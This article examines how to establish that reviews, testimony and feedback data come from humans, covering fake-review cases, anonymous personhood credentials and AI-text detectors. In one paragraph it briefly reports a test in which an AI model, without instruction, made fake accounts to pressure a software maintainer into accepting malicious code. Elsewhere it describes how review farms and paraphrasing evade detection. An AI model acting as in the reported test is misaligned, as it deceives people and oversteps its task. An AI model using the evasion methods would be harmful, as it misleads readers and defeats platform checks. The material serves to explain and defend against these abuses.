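# Proving that reviews, testimony and feedback data come from humans

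## What it means for feedback to come from a human

Human feedback is information that people value because a person gave it. It includes product reviews, testimonials, witness testimony, comments to government agencies, survey answers and the ratings that developers use to train AI models. A fluent, specific paragraph about a meal or a car repair used to be at least weak evidence that somebody had eaten the meal or owned the car. Language models now produce such paragraphs at almost no cost, so anyone who relies on human feedback needs another reason to believe a human gave it.

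A review is an account of a product, service or business by someone who claims to have used it. Shoppers trust it because the writer is not the seller. They trust an average rating more than a single review because the average combines many people's separate views. If the seller wrote all the reviews, the average is advertising. According to Consumer Protection WA's *From the Commissioner* (2025), a notice from the Western Australian regulator, genuine reviews inform shoppers and encourage businesses to improve, while fake ones make the whole system lose credibility.

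A testimonial is praise from a customer that the business itself selects and publishes. Readers don't expect it to be a fair sample of opinion. It has value because a real customer was willing to vouch for the business, so it has none if the customer is invented.

Testimony is a statement of fact that a witness gives to a court or official inquiry, usually under oath or a similar promise. The court can punish a witness who lies, and lawyers can question the witness's memory of the events, which is possible only if someone saw them.

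Feedback data are answers, ratings and labels that an organisation gathers in bulk to learn what people think. Examples include survey replies and preference data (records of which of two or more model answers a rater judged better). If a model supplied the answers, the results describe the model, though they may look much like results from people.

### Four separate claims

The statement that a piece of feedback "comes from a human" can mean any of four things:

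- Distinct person: a real human being is behind the submission, and the same human being is not also behind other submissions that pass as different people's.
- Participation: that person took part on this occasion.
- Own words or judgement: the person formed the opinion or wrote the text, and did not merely pass on somebody else's or a model's.
- Real experience: the person bought the product, saw the event or otherwise did what the feedback describes.

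People often take evidence for one of these as evidence for another, but each can hold while another fails. Suppose a diner has a bad meal and describes it five times from five accounts. The diner took part, the words are the diner's own and the meal really was bad, but the reviews appear to come from five customers instead of one. Computer security specialists call this a Sybil attack, in which one actor uses many accounts to pose as many people. A Sybil attack need not involve any AI writing. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes digital credentials that show their holder is a real and distinct person without revealing who. It describes a large number of AI-run accounts that only repost what real people have written, creating the false appearance that many other people agree.

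A review can carry a real customer's name even though that customer took no part in it. In *Action Taken Against Lambency Detailing for AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Sgcarmart.com* (July 2025), the Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore announced that a car detailing business had posted five-star reviews in its own customers' names for two years. The car sales site Sgcarmart provided a QR code that let anyone leave feedback without an account. The business used the code to submit reviews with customers' names, vehicle registration numbers and photographs, and had ChatGPT write text to match the service each customer had received. One customer found a review under her own name and complained, and seven others confirmed that they had not consented to theirs.

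The same abuse can happen without a language model. CCCS's *Loft Home Furnishing Caught Posting Fake Customer Reviews* (2024) describes complaints from customers of a furniture shop who found reviews under their initials on the shop's website. In Australia, the platform Service Seeking emailed customers a review that the business had drafted. If a customer did not respond within three days, the platform treated the silence as participation and published the review. A court ordered the company to pay $600,000 in penalties, according to the law firm Maddocks.

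Experience is the hardest of the four to judge from the feedback itself. Someone can write a vivid review of a hotel they have never entered, without help and from a single account. Nobody could detect the problem by checking the writer or the prose, only by consulting an outside record. Mothership (2026) reported on a Singapore beauty chain that usually matches reviews to appointment records, treatment notes or payments. When a batch of hostile reviews appeared and somebody messaged the chain offering to have negative reviews removed, staff searched the affected branches' records and could not match the reviews to any customer. Many of the reviews also lacked any detail of a visit. This is good evidence that a whole batch is fake, but weaker evidence against any single review, since a genuine customer may post under a nickname. Appointment records also can't show who wrote a review, because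 a real customer who had a model write hers would still match.

### The Reputifly case

In September 2026 the Singapore commission announced its largest fake review investigation by number of businesses. The Business Times' *45 businesses, fake review provider taken to task over fabricated online reviews* (2026) reports the commission's statement that two websites, BuyReviewSG and GetReviewSG, had provided fake reviews to about 100 businesses. Both sites belonged to the sole director of the digital marketing company Reputifly, who had begun providing fake reviews in or before 2023. The reviews were for platforms including Google, Facebook, Tripadvisor, Carousell, Yelp and Trustpilot.

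AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) describes a service that divided the work of producing and posting reviews between AI, clients and hired people. According to The Business Times, a business bought a package of reviews to be posted at intervals. AI wrote the reviews in varied styles, with deliberate imperfections, so that they would pass as the work of different customers. Clients edited the drafts, and the operator paid people it had recruited on the messaging app Telegram to post them. Clients could manage their ratings through a dashboard.

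Such labour is cheap. In *Inside Singapore's fake review trade*, a video report for the broadcaster CNA, Rahman (2026) found listings offering S$1 to S$2 per review. According to the commission, buyers of fake reviews include restaurants, doctors, lawyers and tuition agencies.

The first phase of the investigation covered the provider and 47 of its clients. Forty-five of the clients admitted buying fake reviews and gave the regulator formal undertakings to stop, remove the reviews, and publish an apology for six months on their websites, on social media and at their premises. The provider admitted to generating the content, paying the reviewers and making the reviews appear authentic. He undertook to close the service and publish his own apology, and volunteered to give the proceeds to charity. The other two clients declined to sign on the commission's terms and remain under investigation.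 A second phase is looking at the remaining clients and other businesses that may have bought fake reviews.

Some fake reviews stayed online after businesses had admitted to them. One client, Harmony Funeral Care, said that four of its reviews were still visible on 30 September although it had reported them to the platforms, according to AsiaOne's *Businesses apologise after consumer watchdog uncovers fake review operation* (2026). The company had replied publicly to each one, saying that the review did not reflect a genuine customer's experience.

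Only some of the four claims hold in this case. The people who posted were real. If each of them used a single account of their own, they were also distinct, and no Sybil attack took place. They also took part, since a person chose to press the button each time. But the words were not theirs, and there was no genuine experience behind them. The Business Times quotes the commission's chief executive objecting that consumers should be able to expect reviews to reflect "genuine experiences, not manufactured ones".

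When a client rewrote a review, some of its words came from a person rather than a model, but that person was the owner of the business that the review praised. A rule that required only that a person had written the text would therefore not address what was wrong with such a review, or the older practice of paying a human ghostwriter.

Each part of the service also defeats a different kind of check. Varied styles and planted mistakes make machine prose harder to recognise, while hired posters can satisfy a test for a live human. In the Lambency Detailing investigation, CCCS had used algorithms that revealed mass postings of five-star reviews on certain dates. Reputifly's packages avoided such clusters by spreading reviews out over time. The evidence is strong because it rests largely on admissions by the seller and 45 of the buyers, but it covers only one operator and includes no estimate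 of how many reviews on these platforms are fake.

### Three routes for AI text

AI text reaches a review page or a survey in three main ways, and the person's part is different in each.

In an AI-assisted response, a person decides to respond, and a model writes or revises some or all of the answer. Such a response may be entirely honest.

A person may instead post text that somebody else supplies. The Telegram recruits did this, contributing an account and a few moments of their time. The text can be identical to an AI-assisted response by a real customer, so nobody can reliably tell the two apart by reading them.

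Finally, in an agentic response, an AI agent reads the question, composes the answer and submits it on its own. Agents can also invent the people they speak for. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a July 2026 test at AISI in which a model made fake accounts to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, and the maintainer refused the code.

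The routes can overlap. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone could prove their personhood to a dating site and then hand the account to an AI agent to run a romance scam. They defend the credential on the grounds that it limits such a person to one or a few profiles, when they might otherwise have run hundreds. That is a reasonable answer to the problem of scale, but it does not establish who took part in any given conversation.

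A different difficulty is that honest assistance makes "human-written" a matter of degree. Dictation software turns speech into text and may correct a few words. A translation program produces every word, but the opinion and the facts are still the speaker's. Adler and colleagues mention people who have lost the ability to speak fluently and use an AI-powered voice, and it would be wrong to call what they say through it less human. The model contributes more when a customer types "food cold, waiter rude" and asks for 150 words. To reach that length, it may invent details, such as a cold soup that the customer never ordered. At the far end, the customer only picks a star rating and the model writes the whole review.

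Whether feedback is still a person's own depends less on how many of the words a machine wrote than on whether the model added facts or judgements the person did not already hold, and whether the person read the result and meant it. A translated review may contain none of the customer's original words and still report exactly what the customer thinks. That makes it better than a review in which a model inserted a single sentence about an imaginary refund. The test is harder to apply when people come to agree with a fluent draft they would never have written, because afterwards even they may find it hard to tell whether they held the opinion before reading it.

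How much help is acceptable also depends on what the reader wants from the feedback. Most readers of a restaurant review care about the meal and won't mind if the reviewer had help with the wording. A court may need a witness's exact words, because small differences in wording can matter under questioning. Preference data is collected for the rater's judgement, so a rater who asks a model which of two answers is better and copies its choice has contributed nothing, even though the submission contains no model-written text.

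### False positives, false negatives and base rates

Any check for AI-made feedback makes two kinds of error: false positives, where it flags human work as AI-made, and false negatives, where it lets AI-made work through. Making a check stricter usually reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

How far a flag can be trusted depends on the base rate, which is the share of all submissions that are AI-made, as well as on the detector's error rates. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-made reviews and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If a site receives 10,000 reviews and 2% are AI-made, the detector flags 180 of the 200 AI-made reviews and 490 of the 9,800 human ones. Nearly three in four of the 670 flagged reviews were therefore written by humans.

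Now suppose that 40% of the reviews are AI-made. The same detector flags 3,600 AI-made reviews and 300 human ones, so only about one flag in thirteen is wrong. The detector has not improved, and its clean results have become less reliable because 400 of the 6,100 reviews that passed are AI-made, compared with 20 of 9,330 before.

The base rate of AI-made reviews is seldom known, and it can differ between a quiet local forum and a product page where sellers compete for high ratings. It also depends on how much AI assistance a review can have and still count as human. If a review that a person dictated and an AI tidied counts as AI-made, the base rate rises and a flag on that review is correct rather than a false positive.

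Mistaking people for bots harms them. Adler and colleagues note that users are already falsely accused of being bots, and that websites must weigh how much abuse they will tolerate against how many legitimate users they may lose through stricter limits. A review site that wrongly hides one genuine review among thousands does its readers little harm, though the writer may feel insulted. But a court that wrongly sets aside a genuine witness statement could decide the case incorrectly.

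## Credentials that prove a person without naming them

One way to avoid mistaking human writers for machines is to ask for evidence that a person is behind the account, instead of judging the prose. Websites already ask for photographs of passports and for phone numbers. But a passport reveals far more than a review site needs, and a phone number proves little because one buyer can acquire hundreds. In 2024, Adler and colleagues proposed a personhood credential that, like a passport, would be hard to collect in bulk but would reveal less than a phone number.

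The idea goes back to the 1980s, when cryptographers proposed anonymous credentials, which let a holder prove a single fact, such as being over 18, without revealing anything else. Blockchain communities later built "proof of personhood" systems to stop members from voting many times under different names. Adler and colleagues argue that AI makes such tools more urgent. Their design relies on their judgement that AI cannot pass for a person offline or break well-designed cryptography. Issuers would have to keep re-examining that judgement, because anyone who learned to break the cryptography could forge unlimited credentials.

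### The two requirements

Adler and colleagues define a personhood credential system by two requirements:

- Credential limit: an issuer gives each person at most one credential, and takes steps to limit the damage when holders transfer credentials or thieves take them.
- Unlinkable pseudonymity: the holder has a separate pseudonym at every service, and nobody can connect those pseudonyms through the credential, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

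Each issuer gives a person only one credential, so someone who qualifies with three issuers can hold three. Adler and colleagues prefer this to a single worldwide issuer, because people who distrusted that issuer would have to use it anyway or go without a credential. Someone with three credentials can still abuse them, but far less than someone with 100 could.

To refuse someone a second credential, an issuer has to remember something about the people it has enrolled, but anonymity requires that nobody can look a holder up afterwards. The design therefore separates enrolment from use. The issuer examines the person closely at enrolment and learns nothing about how the credential is used later. The service sees each use without learning anything about who the person is.

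### Enrolment, issue and proof

Suppose a reviewer called Mei wants a credential. She shows the issuer her passport, and the issuer checks that it is genuine and that nobody has enrolled with it before. The issuer can record that the passport has been used without recording which credential Mei received. It also has to avoid leaving indirect clues. For example, if one log lists the passport at 10.42 and another lists a new credential at 10.42, anybody with both logs can link the credential to Mei's passport.

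Mei's phone then creates a private key, a long random number that stays on the phone, and uses it to compute a second number, the public key. There is no practical way to compute the private key from the public one. The issuer lets Mei add only one public key to its list of valid keys.

If Mei proved her membership by showing sites her public key, they would all see the same key and could work together to track her across the internet. She needs to prove that she holds the private key for some entry on the list without revealing which one.

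A zero-knowledge proof makes this possible by letting one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the simplest versions, the checker sends a series of random challenges. Someone who knows the secret can answer all of them, but a bluffer has an even chance of failing each one, so the chance of bluffing through 20 is about one in a million. The answers mix the secret with fresh random numbers, so the checker cannot work out the secret from the answers. Newer versions replace the exchange with one short message.

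Searching a list of millions of keys for every review would be impractical. World ID, a credential system that scans people's irises, avoids this by using a Merkle tree, according to *Incognito Actions*, a page of Worldcoin's developer documentation. A Merkle tree combines the keys in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single short value represents the whole list. Proving that one key is among 18 million takes a path of about 25 steps, and a holder can prove that she knows a valid path without revealing it.

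### The tag that stops a second review

Membership alone would not stop Mei from posting a thousand reviews. Each proof is anonymous, so the site could not tell that all thousand came from one member. Her phone therefore sends a tag along with the proof:

tag = H(secret, service, item)

H is a one-way function, or hash. The same inputs always produce the same output, a slight change to any input produces an unrelated output, and nobody can feasibly work out the inputs from the output. The secret is Mei's private key or a number tied to it, the service is the review site, and the item is the product. Cryptographers call the resulting tag a nullifier. It resembles the unique identifiers that early electronic cash systems used to stop people from spending a digital coin twice.

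If Mei made up a tag, it would fail the check, because the zero-knowledge proof covers the tag too. She proves that she knows a secret whose public key is on the issuer's list, and that hashing this same secret with the site and the product gives the tag.

In the example below, Mei and another member, Tom, use two review sites that accept the same issuer. The tags are invented and much shorter than real ones.

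| Reviewer | Site | Product | Tag | What the site does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei | A | Kettle | 7c2e | Finds no match, accepts the review and stores the tag |
| Mei, second attempt | A | Kettle | 7c2e | Finds a match and refuses |
| Mei | A | Toaster | b904 | Accepts |
| Tom | A | Kettle | e83d | Accepts |
| Mei | B | Kettle | 51fa | Accepts |

If the owners of the two sites compare databases, they find 7c2e in one and 51fa in the other, with nothing to suggest that the same person produced both. They would need Mei's secret to test for a link.

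The secret has to be long and random. If it were a nine-digit passport number, a site could hash all one billion possibilities and look for a match. In this simple scheme, a thief who copied the secret from Mei's phone could also recompute her old tags and find her reviews on any site whose records they could see.

Working systems follow the same pattern. World's documentation describes the tag as unique to each combination of user, app and "action", which the developer defines, such as reviewing a particular kettle. By default a person can verify once per action, according to Worldcoin's *Technical Reference*, though the developer can change the limit. The site has to check the proof on its own server because users can tamper with anything that runs in their browser.

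The inputs to the tag determine what the site can cap. If the tag includes the product, Mei can review each product on site A once, and the tags do not show that her kettle and toaster reviews have the same author. If the site leaves the product out, Mei has one lasting pseudonym there. The site can then suspend her and recognise her if she returns under a new name, but it can also build a profile of everything she reviews.

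Some systems widen the scope further. human.tech's *Action IDs* describes a default that lets a person verify only one blockchain address across all participating applications, and recommends it for most uses as the strongest protection against Sybil attacks. This default has a serious drawback for reviews, because every site can track a reviewer by the same address.

World has moved towards shorter-lived tags. The version of World ID it announced in April 2026 has one-time-use nullifiers, and according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*, each verification creates a token specific to the service that asked for it. A token that changed on every attempt could not by itself enforce one review per product, because a review site would need some value that repeats when the same person tries to review the same product again.

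### Issuers and the evidence they rely on

The cryptography limits each entry on the list to one post per product, but whether each entry corresponds to one human being depends on what the issuer checked.

A passport is good evidence of a distinct person because few people can obtain several. Electronic passports also contain a chip with cryptographically signed data, so an independent developer can build an anonymous credential on top of an electronic passport. Identity cards in the United States often lack such a chip, and online checks of them tend to rely on photographs or video, which AI can fake. The government of British Columbia already issues a credential similar to the one that Adler and colleagues propose.

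A digital identity wallet is an app that stores credentials of this kind on a phone. The European Union's eIDAS 2.0 regulation mandates wallets across the bloc (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026, *AI Identity*). But a wallet does not automatically make a person's pseudonyms unlinkable. If it presents the same signed document to two sites, they can match the copies and link them to the same person. Estonia's national identity card, which citizens use to sign contracts online, openly identifies the signer.

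Private identity apps can run into trouble with regulators. Yoti was due to halt its Digital ID app in Spain on 10 September 2026 after the Spanish data protection authority fined it €950,000 over biometric data, according to Rijo (*Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*, 2026). Existing users keep the app but lose updates, and an appeal could restore it to the app stores.

**Iris scans.** World, formerly Worldcoin, enrols people with a device called the Orb, which scans the iris to check that the person has not enrolled before. Nearly everyone has an iris, so the method can reach people without official documents. The technology comes from Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The personhood credentials paper states that it endorses no particular system, though two of its three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI.

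People can also get a World ID without visiting an Orb. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) lists a selfie and a government identity document as the other verification levels, and each service decides which level to require. A World ID badge on one site may therefore be much stronger evidence than the same badge on another.

The different levels also complicate the enrolment figures. In April 2025 World had about 26.1 million ID holders, but only 12.35 million of them had verified IDs, according to Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs*. In July 2026 Eightco (2026), an investor in the World Foundation, reported that more than 39 million people had joined and more than 18 million had been verified by an Orb. For a review site that wants distinct people, the relevant figure is the 18 million, or roughly one in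 450 people alive.

Reports conflict on how often people use the credential. World's April release quoted an executive's figure of more than 450 million uses, but Biometric Update reported 150 million from the same executive. Eightco's later figure of 475 million fits World's figure better, but Eightco has a financial interest in World's success.

Tinder users in Japan, the United States and some other markets who are scanned by World's Orb can display a badge and get five free promotions of their profile. The contract-signing service Docusign is working with World to confirm that signers are human. The band Thirty Seconds to Mars will reserve some tickets on its 2027 tour for verified humans. None of the partners World named in its April release is a review platform.

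**Social vouching.** An issuer can also rely on existing members to vouch for newcomers, a method known as a web of trust. The first members need some other evidence, such as identity documents or attendance at an event where everyone enrols at the same time. Vouching can show that a person exists, but it is weaker evidence that they haven't already enrolled. Someone with separate circles of friends at work and at a football club could get a credential through each. These systems have also been small. In 2022, Proof of Humanity had roughly 17,000 members and Idena had several thousand, according to Adler and colleagues.

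Device attestation is a signed statement from a chip in a phone or security key that the device is genuine. It can be private, easy and quick, but it provides no evidence that each attestation comes from a different person, since someone who owns 20 phones can produce 20 valid ones. Passkeys, which replace passwords with a key stored on a device or in an account, have the same limitation. Using one usually involves touching a sensor or unlocking the phone, which suggests that somebody was present.

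Reddit has adopted passkeys, though it acknowledged in its post announcing human verification, quoted by Biometric Update, that a passkey offers "no proof of individuality" and shows only that "a human probably did something". Reddit looks for signs of automation, such as how quickly an account writes, and asks only suspicious accounts to verify. Those that fail may face restrictions, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Reddit began with passkeys and Face ID, and is considering World ID.

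This approach makes sense for hindering bots on a discussion site without questioning millions of ordinary users. It would help much less on a product page, where the main worry is one seller with many accounts, because the seller is human and can pass the test for each account.

### Lending, selling and losing credentials

A valid proof shows that someone used Mei's secret, but not that it was Mei, since she may have lent her phone, sold access to it or had it stolen.

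Adler and colleagues recommend that credentials expire quickly or that issuers periodically check that the original holder still controls them, for example by asking to see the passport again. They also expect the limit on credentials per person to raise the price of a sale, because someone who sells their only credential gives up access to every service that requires it.

These measures work better against thieves than against willing sellers, who can renew a credential when it expires and hand it over again. A holder may also keep the credential and sell its use. Adler and colleagues foresee "authentication farms", in which people verify accounts and pass them to bots, much as workers today earn a fraction of a cent solving CAPTCHA puzzles for bots.

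One proposed defence against people selling access to their credentials is to limit how many times each credential can be used on a service. The benefit to a review site depends on whether the limit covers the whole site or each product. If each person can verify only one account per site, a review-farm worker has one account to sell there, and the site can suspend it. If the limit is one review per product and there is no account to suspend, the worker can rent out the credential for every product in the catalogue.

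If Mei loses her phone and the issuer gives her a new credential with a new secret, her tag for the kettle changes, and site A will accept a second review. Renewing an expired credential has the same effect unless the new one keeps the old secret. Without the old secret, a system with three-month credentials could allow her four kettle reviews a year.

Adler and colleagues recognise that easy replacement helps honest people who lose their phones but weakens the limit on credentials. An issuer can manage replacements more strictly if it records who holds each credential, but users then lose some privacy. World's 2026 upgrade replaced the single key with a public registry record that can include several keys. Users can cancel a lost key and keep the same identity, and appoint a recovery agent in case they lose access, according to Coinlive.

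### Mistaken and dishonest issuers

An issuer may enrol the same person twice by mistake, and a dishonest issuer can add invented people to its list. Unlinkability makes this fraud harder to discover, because a site cannot trace a suspicious proof back to an entry and check who that person is.

As remedies, Adler and colleagues suggest outside audits, published software and a choice of issuers, so that a site can stop accepting an issuer it no longer trusts. World, for instance, has released the schematics of the Orb. The schematics let experts examine the design but do not prove that a particular Orb in a shopping centre follows it.

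Having several issuers also creates problems. A site that accepts three of them may receive three reviews of the same kettle from one person. If one of the three sells credentials for invented people, the buyers can post on the site however careful the other two issuers are. Adler and colleagues suggest that sites choose issuers whose eligibility rules do not overlap, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check privately whether somebody has already used it with another issuer. Both methods bring the limit closer to one credential per person, but they reduce the choice that multiple issuers are supposed to provide.

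### Exclusion and loss of privacy

Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may find it especially hard to get or keep one. Iris scans don't require documents, but they do require access to an Orb, and biometric systems can be less accurate for some demographic groups. Adler and colleagues therefore recommend having several kinds of issuer, offering fallback procedures, and keeping credentials optional, so that people need them only for extra features and not for the basic service.

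Even if credentials are optional, a review site that ranks verified reviews higher will show readers less from people who could not or would not enrol. The average rating would then come from reviewers who are more certain to be distinct people but perhaps less representative of customers.

Doing without credentials also excludes people. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, has proposed anonymous credentials for the web partly because sites often treat anyone with strong privacy settings as a bot. People who browse in a private window or through a VPN meet registration walls and endless CAPTCHAs, according to a Mozilla post quoted in Belshaw's *Anonymous credentials for the web (no, not those kind)*.

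The privacy objections to credentials concern enrolment more than use. A zero-knowledge proof hides Mei from the review site, but it cannot protect whatever she gave the issuer. An iris is especially sensitive because she cannot replace it if somebody steals the data. Tools for Humanity said in 2025 that it did not store biometric data and that verification information remained on the holder's phone (Fortune, 2025). However, the system needs something to compare a new scan with to detect a second enrolment. World uses numerical descriptions called iris codes, and its foundation has moved them to a system of secure multi-party computation, which splits data among several parties so that they can compare codes without any one of them seeing a complete code.

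Some regulators have not accepted these protections. Spain and Hong Kong had banned World's operations by June 2025. When the company planned to resume iris scanning in Barcelona in February 2026, Spain's data protection authority warned that this could violate European data protection law. The authority issued the warning as a preventive measure and did not find a violation, PPC Land explains. The relaunch did not go ahead as planned, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

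In October 2025, Colombia's regulator went further and ordered World to close its biometric data operations. It had made the order final by July 2026, according to Moss (2026), in *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin's Iris-Scanning Operation*. Decisions like these affect access as well as privacy, because people who would willingly accept the scan can no longer enrol.

Even a perfectly private credential would not make its holder anonymous online. Sites can still recognise people by their browser, internet address or reused email address. A dishonest site might also ask Mei to upload her passport on the pretext of renewing the credential. Some people, especially those living under repressive governments, may keep quiet because they don't believe the promise of anonymity.

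### Handing a credential to an AI agent

The tag stays the same when a holder gives an AI agent the credential, because the agent uses the holder's secret.

Adler and colleagues see a benefit in delegation when people do it openly. An agent could prove that it acts for a real person, and the site could suspend that person's credential if the agent caused harm. One person with 50 agents would also struggle to pass them off as 50 independent customers. A site that prohibits delegation would have to look for other signs, such as an account that is active at all hours.

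World is building tools for open delegation. It is working with the identity company Okta on Human Principal, a planned product that would let services check whether a human is behind an agent and limit traffic per human. With the software company Vercel, it has already released a step that developers can add to an automated process to require human verification. On a review site, such a step could provide useful evidence that Mei was involved before her agent posted, though she might approve 50 reviews in a minute without reading them.

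Showing what the person authorised is harder. Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth 2.0, a common standard for giving one program limited access to an account, handles delegation from a person to a single agent well, but does not cover chains in which that agent passes the task to another. They found no deployed standard for verifying such chains. A site at the end of a chain might establish that a human started it without knowing whether that human had asked for a review.

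### The cap on numbers and the origin of the words

The credential helps mainly by increasing the number of people needed to produce fake reviews. If a seller wants 200 five-star reviews of one kettle, one employee with 200 accounts could post them all on an ordinary site. On a site that accepts one reliable issuer and allows one review per person per product, the seller needs to use 200 people's credentials. If the site accepts three issuers, 67 people with three credentials each would be enough.

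How much a limit of one review per person per product hinders someone buying reviews depends on what people charge to post them. Rahman found S$1 to S$2 per review on offer in Singapore, and at that rate 200 hired posters would cost S$200 to S$400. They might charge more under such a limit, but they could all use their own credentials, so an issuer would have no sale or theft to detect.

The credential does even less to establish who wrote a review. Mei might write about the kettle herself, paste in a paragraph from a chatbot, or leave the whole job to an agent. In each case, Site A receives an equally valid proof and the same tag, 7c2e, because the tag depends only on her secret, the site and the product.

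A site could make the proof cover the review's text. Nobody could then alter the review without invalidating the proof, and the site would know that the holder of the secret had approved those exact words. But Mei could still approve a review written by a chatbot, and the proof would be just as valid.

Checking her face as she posts would not prove that she wrote the words either. World's integration with the video service Zoom compares the image from a participant's original Orb scan with a live selfie and with the video that others see. A match is strong evidence that the enrolled person is on the call, but it requires that person to show their face. The tool does not analyse audio, and even if it confirmed that the voice was real, a participant could be reading a model's answers aloud.

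Reddit may ask for proof that a human is behind an account, but it does not prohibit people from using AI to write their posts and comments, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*. Individual communities can set stricter rules, but the verification does not show whether a person used AI to write a post, so moderators have to look at the post itself.

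## Judging authorship from the text

Moderators can judge the text of a post by reading it or by running it through a text detector, a program that estimates whether a model wrote it. Even a correct result doesn't show whether the opinion is Mei's or whether she owns the kettle.

### How detectors work

To build a classifier, a developer collects text written by people, has models write counterparts to it, and trains a network to tell the two apart. Saha, Juneja and colleagues credit very large collections of this kind for recent improvements in the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero (*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, 2026). Classifiers can fail on text unlike their training examples. The ones Saha and colleagues trained on peer reviews did poorly on reviews written by models missing from the training set.

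A second method measures how predictable the text is. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and it tends to choose likely ones. Its writing is therefore, on average, less surprising to another model than a person's is. The simplest test averages the logarithms of these probabilities over a text of n words:

score = (1/n) × Σ log p(word | the words before it)

A score closer to zero means more predictable text. DetectGPT, a more elaborate test, swaps a few words and recalculates the score. Almost any swap makes a model's text less probable, because the original wording was already likely, while a swap in human text may raise or lower the score. Binoculars compares the predictions of two related models, which helps correct for subjects on which any writing would seem unpredictable.

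Other checks compare a respondent's answers with one another. People skip survey questions and write two words for one and forty for the next. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that AI agents answer more of the questions and that their answers vary less in length.

Finally, a model's maker can build in a watermark, a statistical pattern in the words the model produces. In one common design, a secret key is used to split the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model favours one half. A person writing unaided picks from the favoured half about half the time, so the maker, who has the key, checks whether a text's words come from it more often than that. The method works only if the maker adds the watermark and lets others check for it, and anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer can leave it out.

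### Short, paraphrased, translated and edited text

Suppose a watermarked model picks from the favoured half of the vocabulary 70% of the time. In a 200-word review, about 140 words would come from that half, and an unaided writer would have less than a one in 100 million chance of matching this. In a 25-word review, the model might pick 18 words from that half, and about one unaided writer in 46 would do the same. On a site with 10,000 human reviews of that length, the test would wrongly flag more than 200.

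Short texts weaken the other methods too, and many product reviews are only about 50 words or fewer. One unusual brand name can swing the average probability of a 25-word review, and there is nothing to compare a single answer with. The machine learning conference NeurIPS (2026) measured the effect on Pangram using ten papers that ChatGPT had written. Pangram flagged all of the text when it processed 250 to 350 words at a time, 91% at about 100 words and 62% at about 50.

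Paraphrasing replaces the words that a watermark or a probability score depends on. Commercial classifiers have become harder to fool this way. After Saha and colleagues had AI-written peer reviews paraphrased to evade detection, Pangram still labelled 92.8% of them wholly or partly AI-written, and GPTZero 86.7%. Those reviews were around 350 words long, so the result may not hold for short product comments.

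When a model translates a text, it replaces every word, even if the opinion is still the writer's own. Saha and colleagues found that such translation caused false positives. NeurIPS tested translation on ten text samples and Pangram flagged none, but ten is too few to be conclusive, because even with a 3% error rate, a test that size would show no errors about three times in four.

A detector can miss a model's text that a person has partly reworded, and it can flag a person's draft that a model has tidied. Saha and colleagues asked models to improve the grammar and flow of human reviews without changing the content. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the results fully AI-written, and GPTZero 3.4%. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) reports a much higher figure for another classifier, MELD, which flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a model had polished, compared with at most 0.4% of pre-2023 reviews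 from any source. MELD is meant to catch edited text as well as generated text, so these flags are not simply mistakes, but an editor cannot tell from them whether a reviewer used a model only for the wording or for the whole review.

### Tests on consumer reviews

Human readers do little better than guessing when they judge whether a review is AI-generated. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could tell real product reviews from AI-generated ones, and participants were right 50.8% of the time. Language models given the same task did no better. Participants were too suspicious of positive reviews and missed fake negative ones, while the models tended to classify most reviews as real.

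*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a paper on Amazon book reviews, cites similar results for other writing. Across six experiments with 4,600 participants, people identified AI-written self-descriptions with 50% to 52% accuracy, and in another study training raised accuracy only to about 55%. However, people who use language models every day for their own writing can identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. A platform could therefore benefit from choosing such people as moderators, though they were tested on texts longer than most reviews.

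Open detectors have also done badly on consumer reviews. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) reports tests on 4,000 human-written and 4,000 AI-written Yelp-style reviews. The best F1 score was 0.669. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of AI texts caught, and a perfect score is 1. A program that flagged every review in a set that is half AI-written would score 0.667.

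Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, saw no conclusive evidence that features of the text reliably identify AI reviews, and looked for AI use indirectly. They compared verified and unverified reviews in a set of 13.8 million from Trustpilot, written in 2023 and 2024, around the dates when OpenAI cut prices or released models. In the week after these dates, ratings in unverified reviews fell relative to verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star reviews. Lerman and colleagues suggest that firms were using AI to attack competitors, but acknowledge that Trustpilot may just be better at removing fake praise. Their method can detect a shift across millions of reviews, but it cannot identify individual AI-written reviews or show how common they are.

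### The survey benchmark

Wang and colleagues built their benchmark, ASURRE, from three surveys that predate widespread use of language models, so people wrote the original answers. One asked PhD students about their studies, one asked researchers about social media, and one asked technology workers about mental health. The answers are short. In the social media survey, a typical respondent wrote nine words across all the open questions.

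The researchers then produced AI versions in three ways. In revision, a model polished a person's answer while keeping its meaning. In full generation, a model saw only the question. In agentic completion, a model read a real respondent's answers and wrote a portrait of that person, covering mood, fluency, effort, themes and usual answer length. A new agent then filled in the survey from the portrait, choosing which questions to skip, and a final pass removed typical signs of AI writing. The agents worked in four modes: following the portrait freely, skipping more questions, writing less, or both skipping more and writing less.

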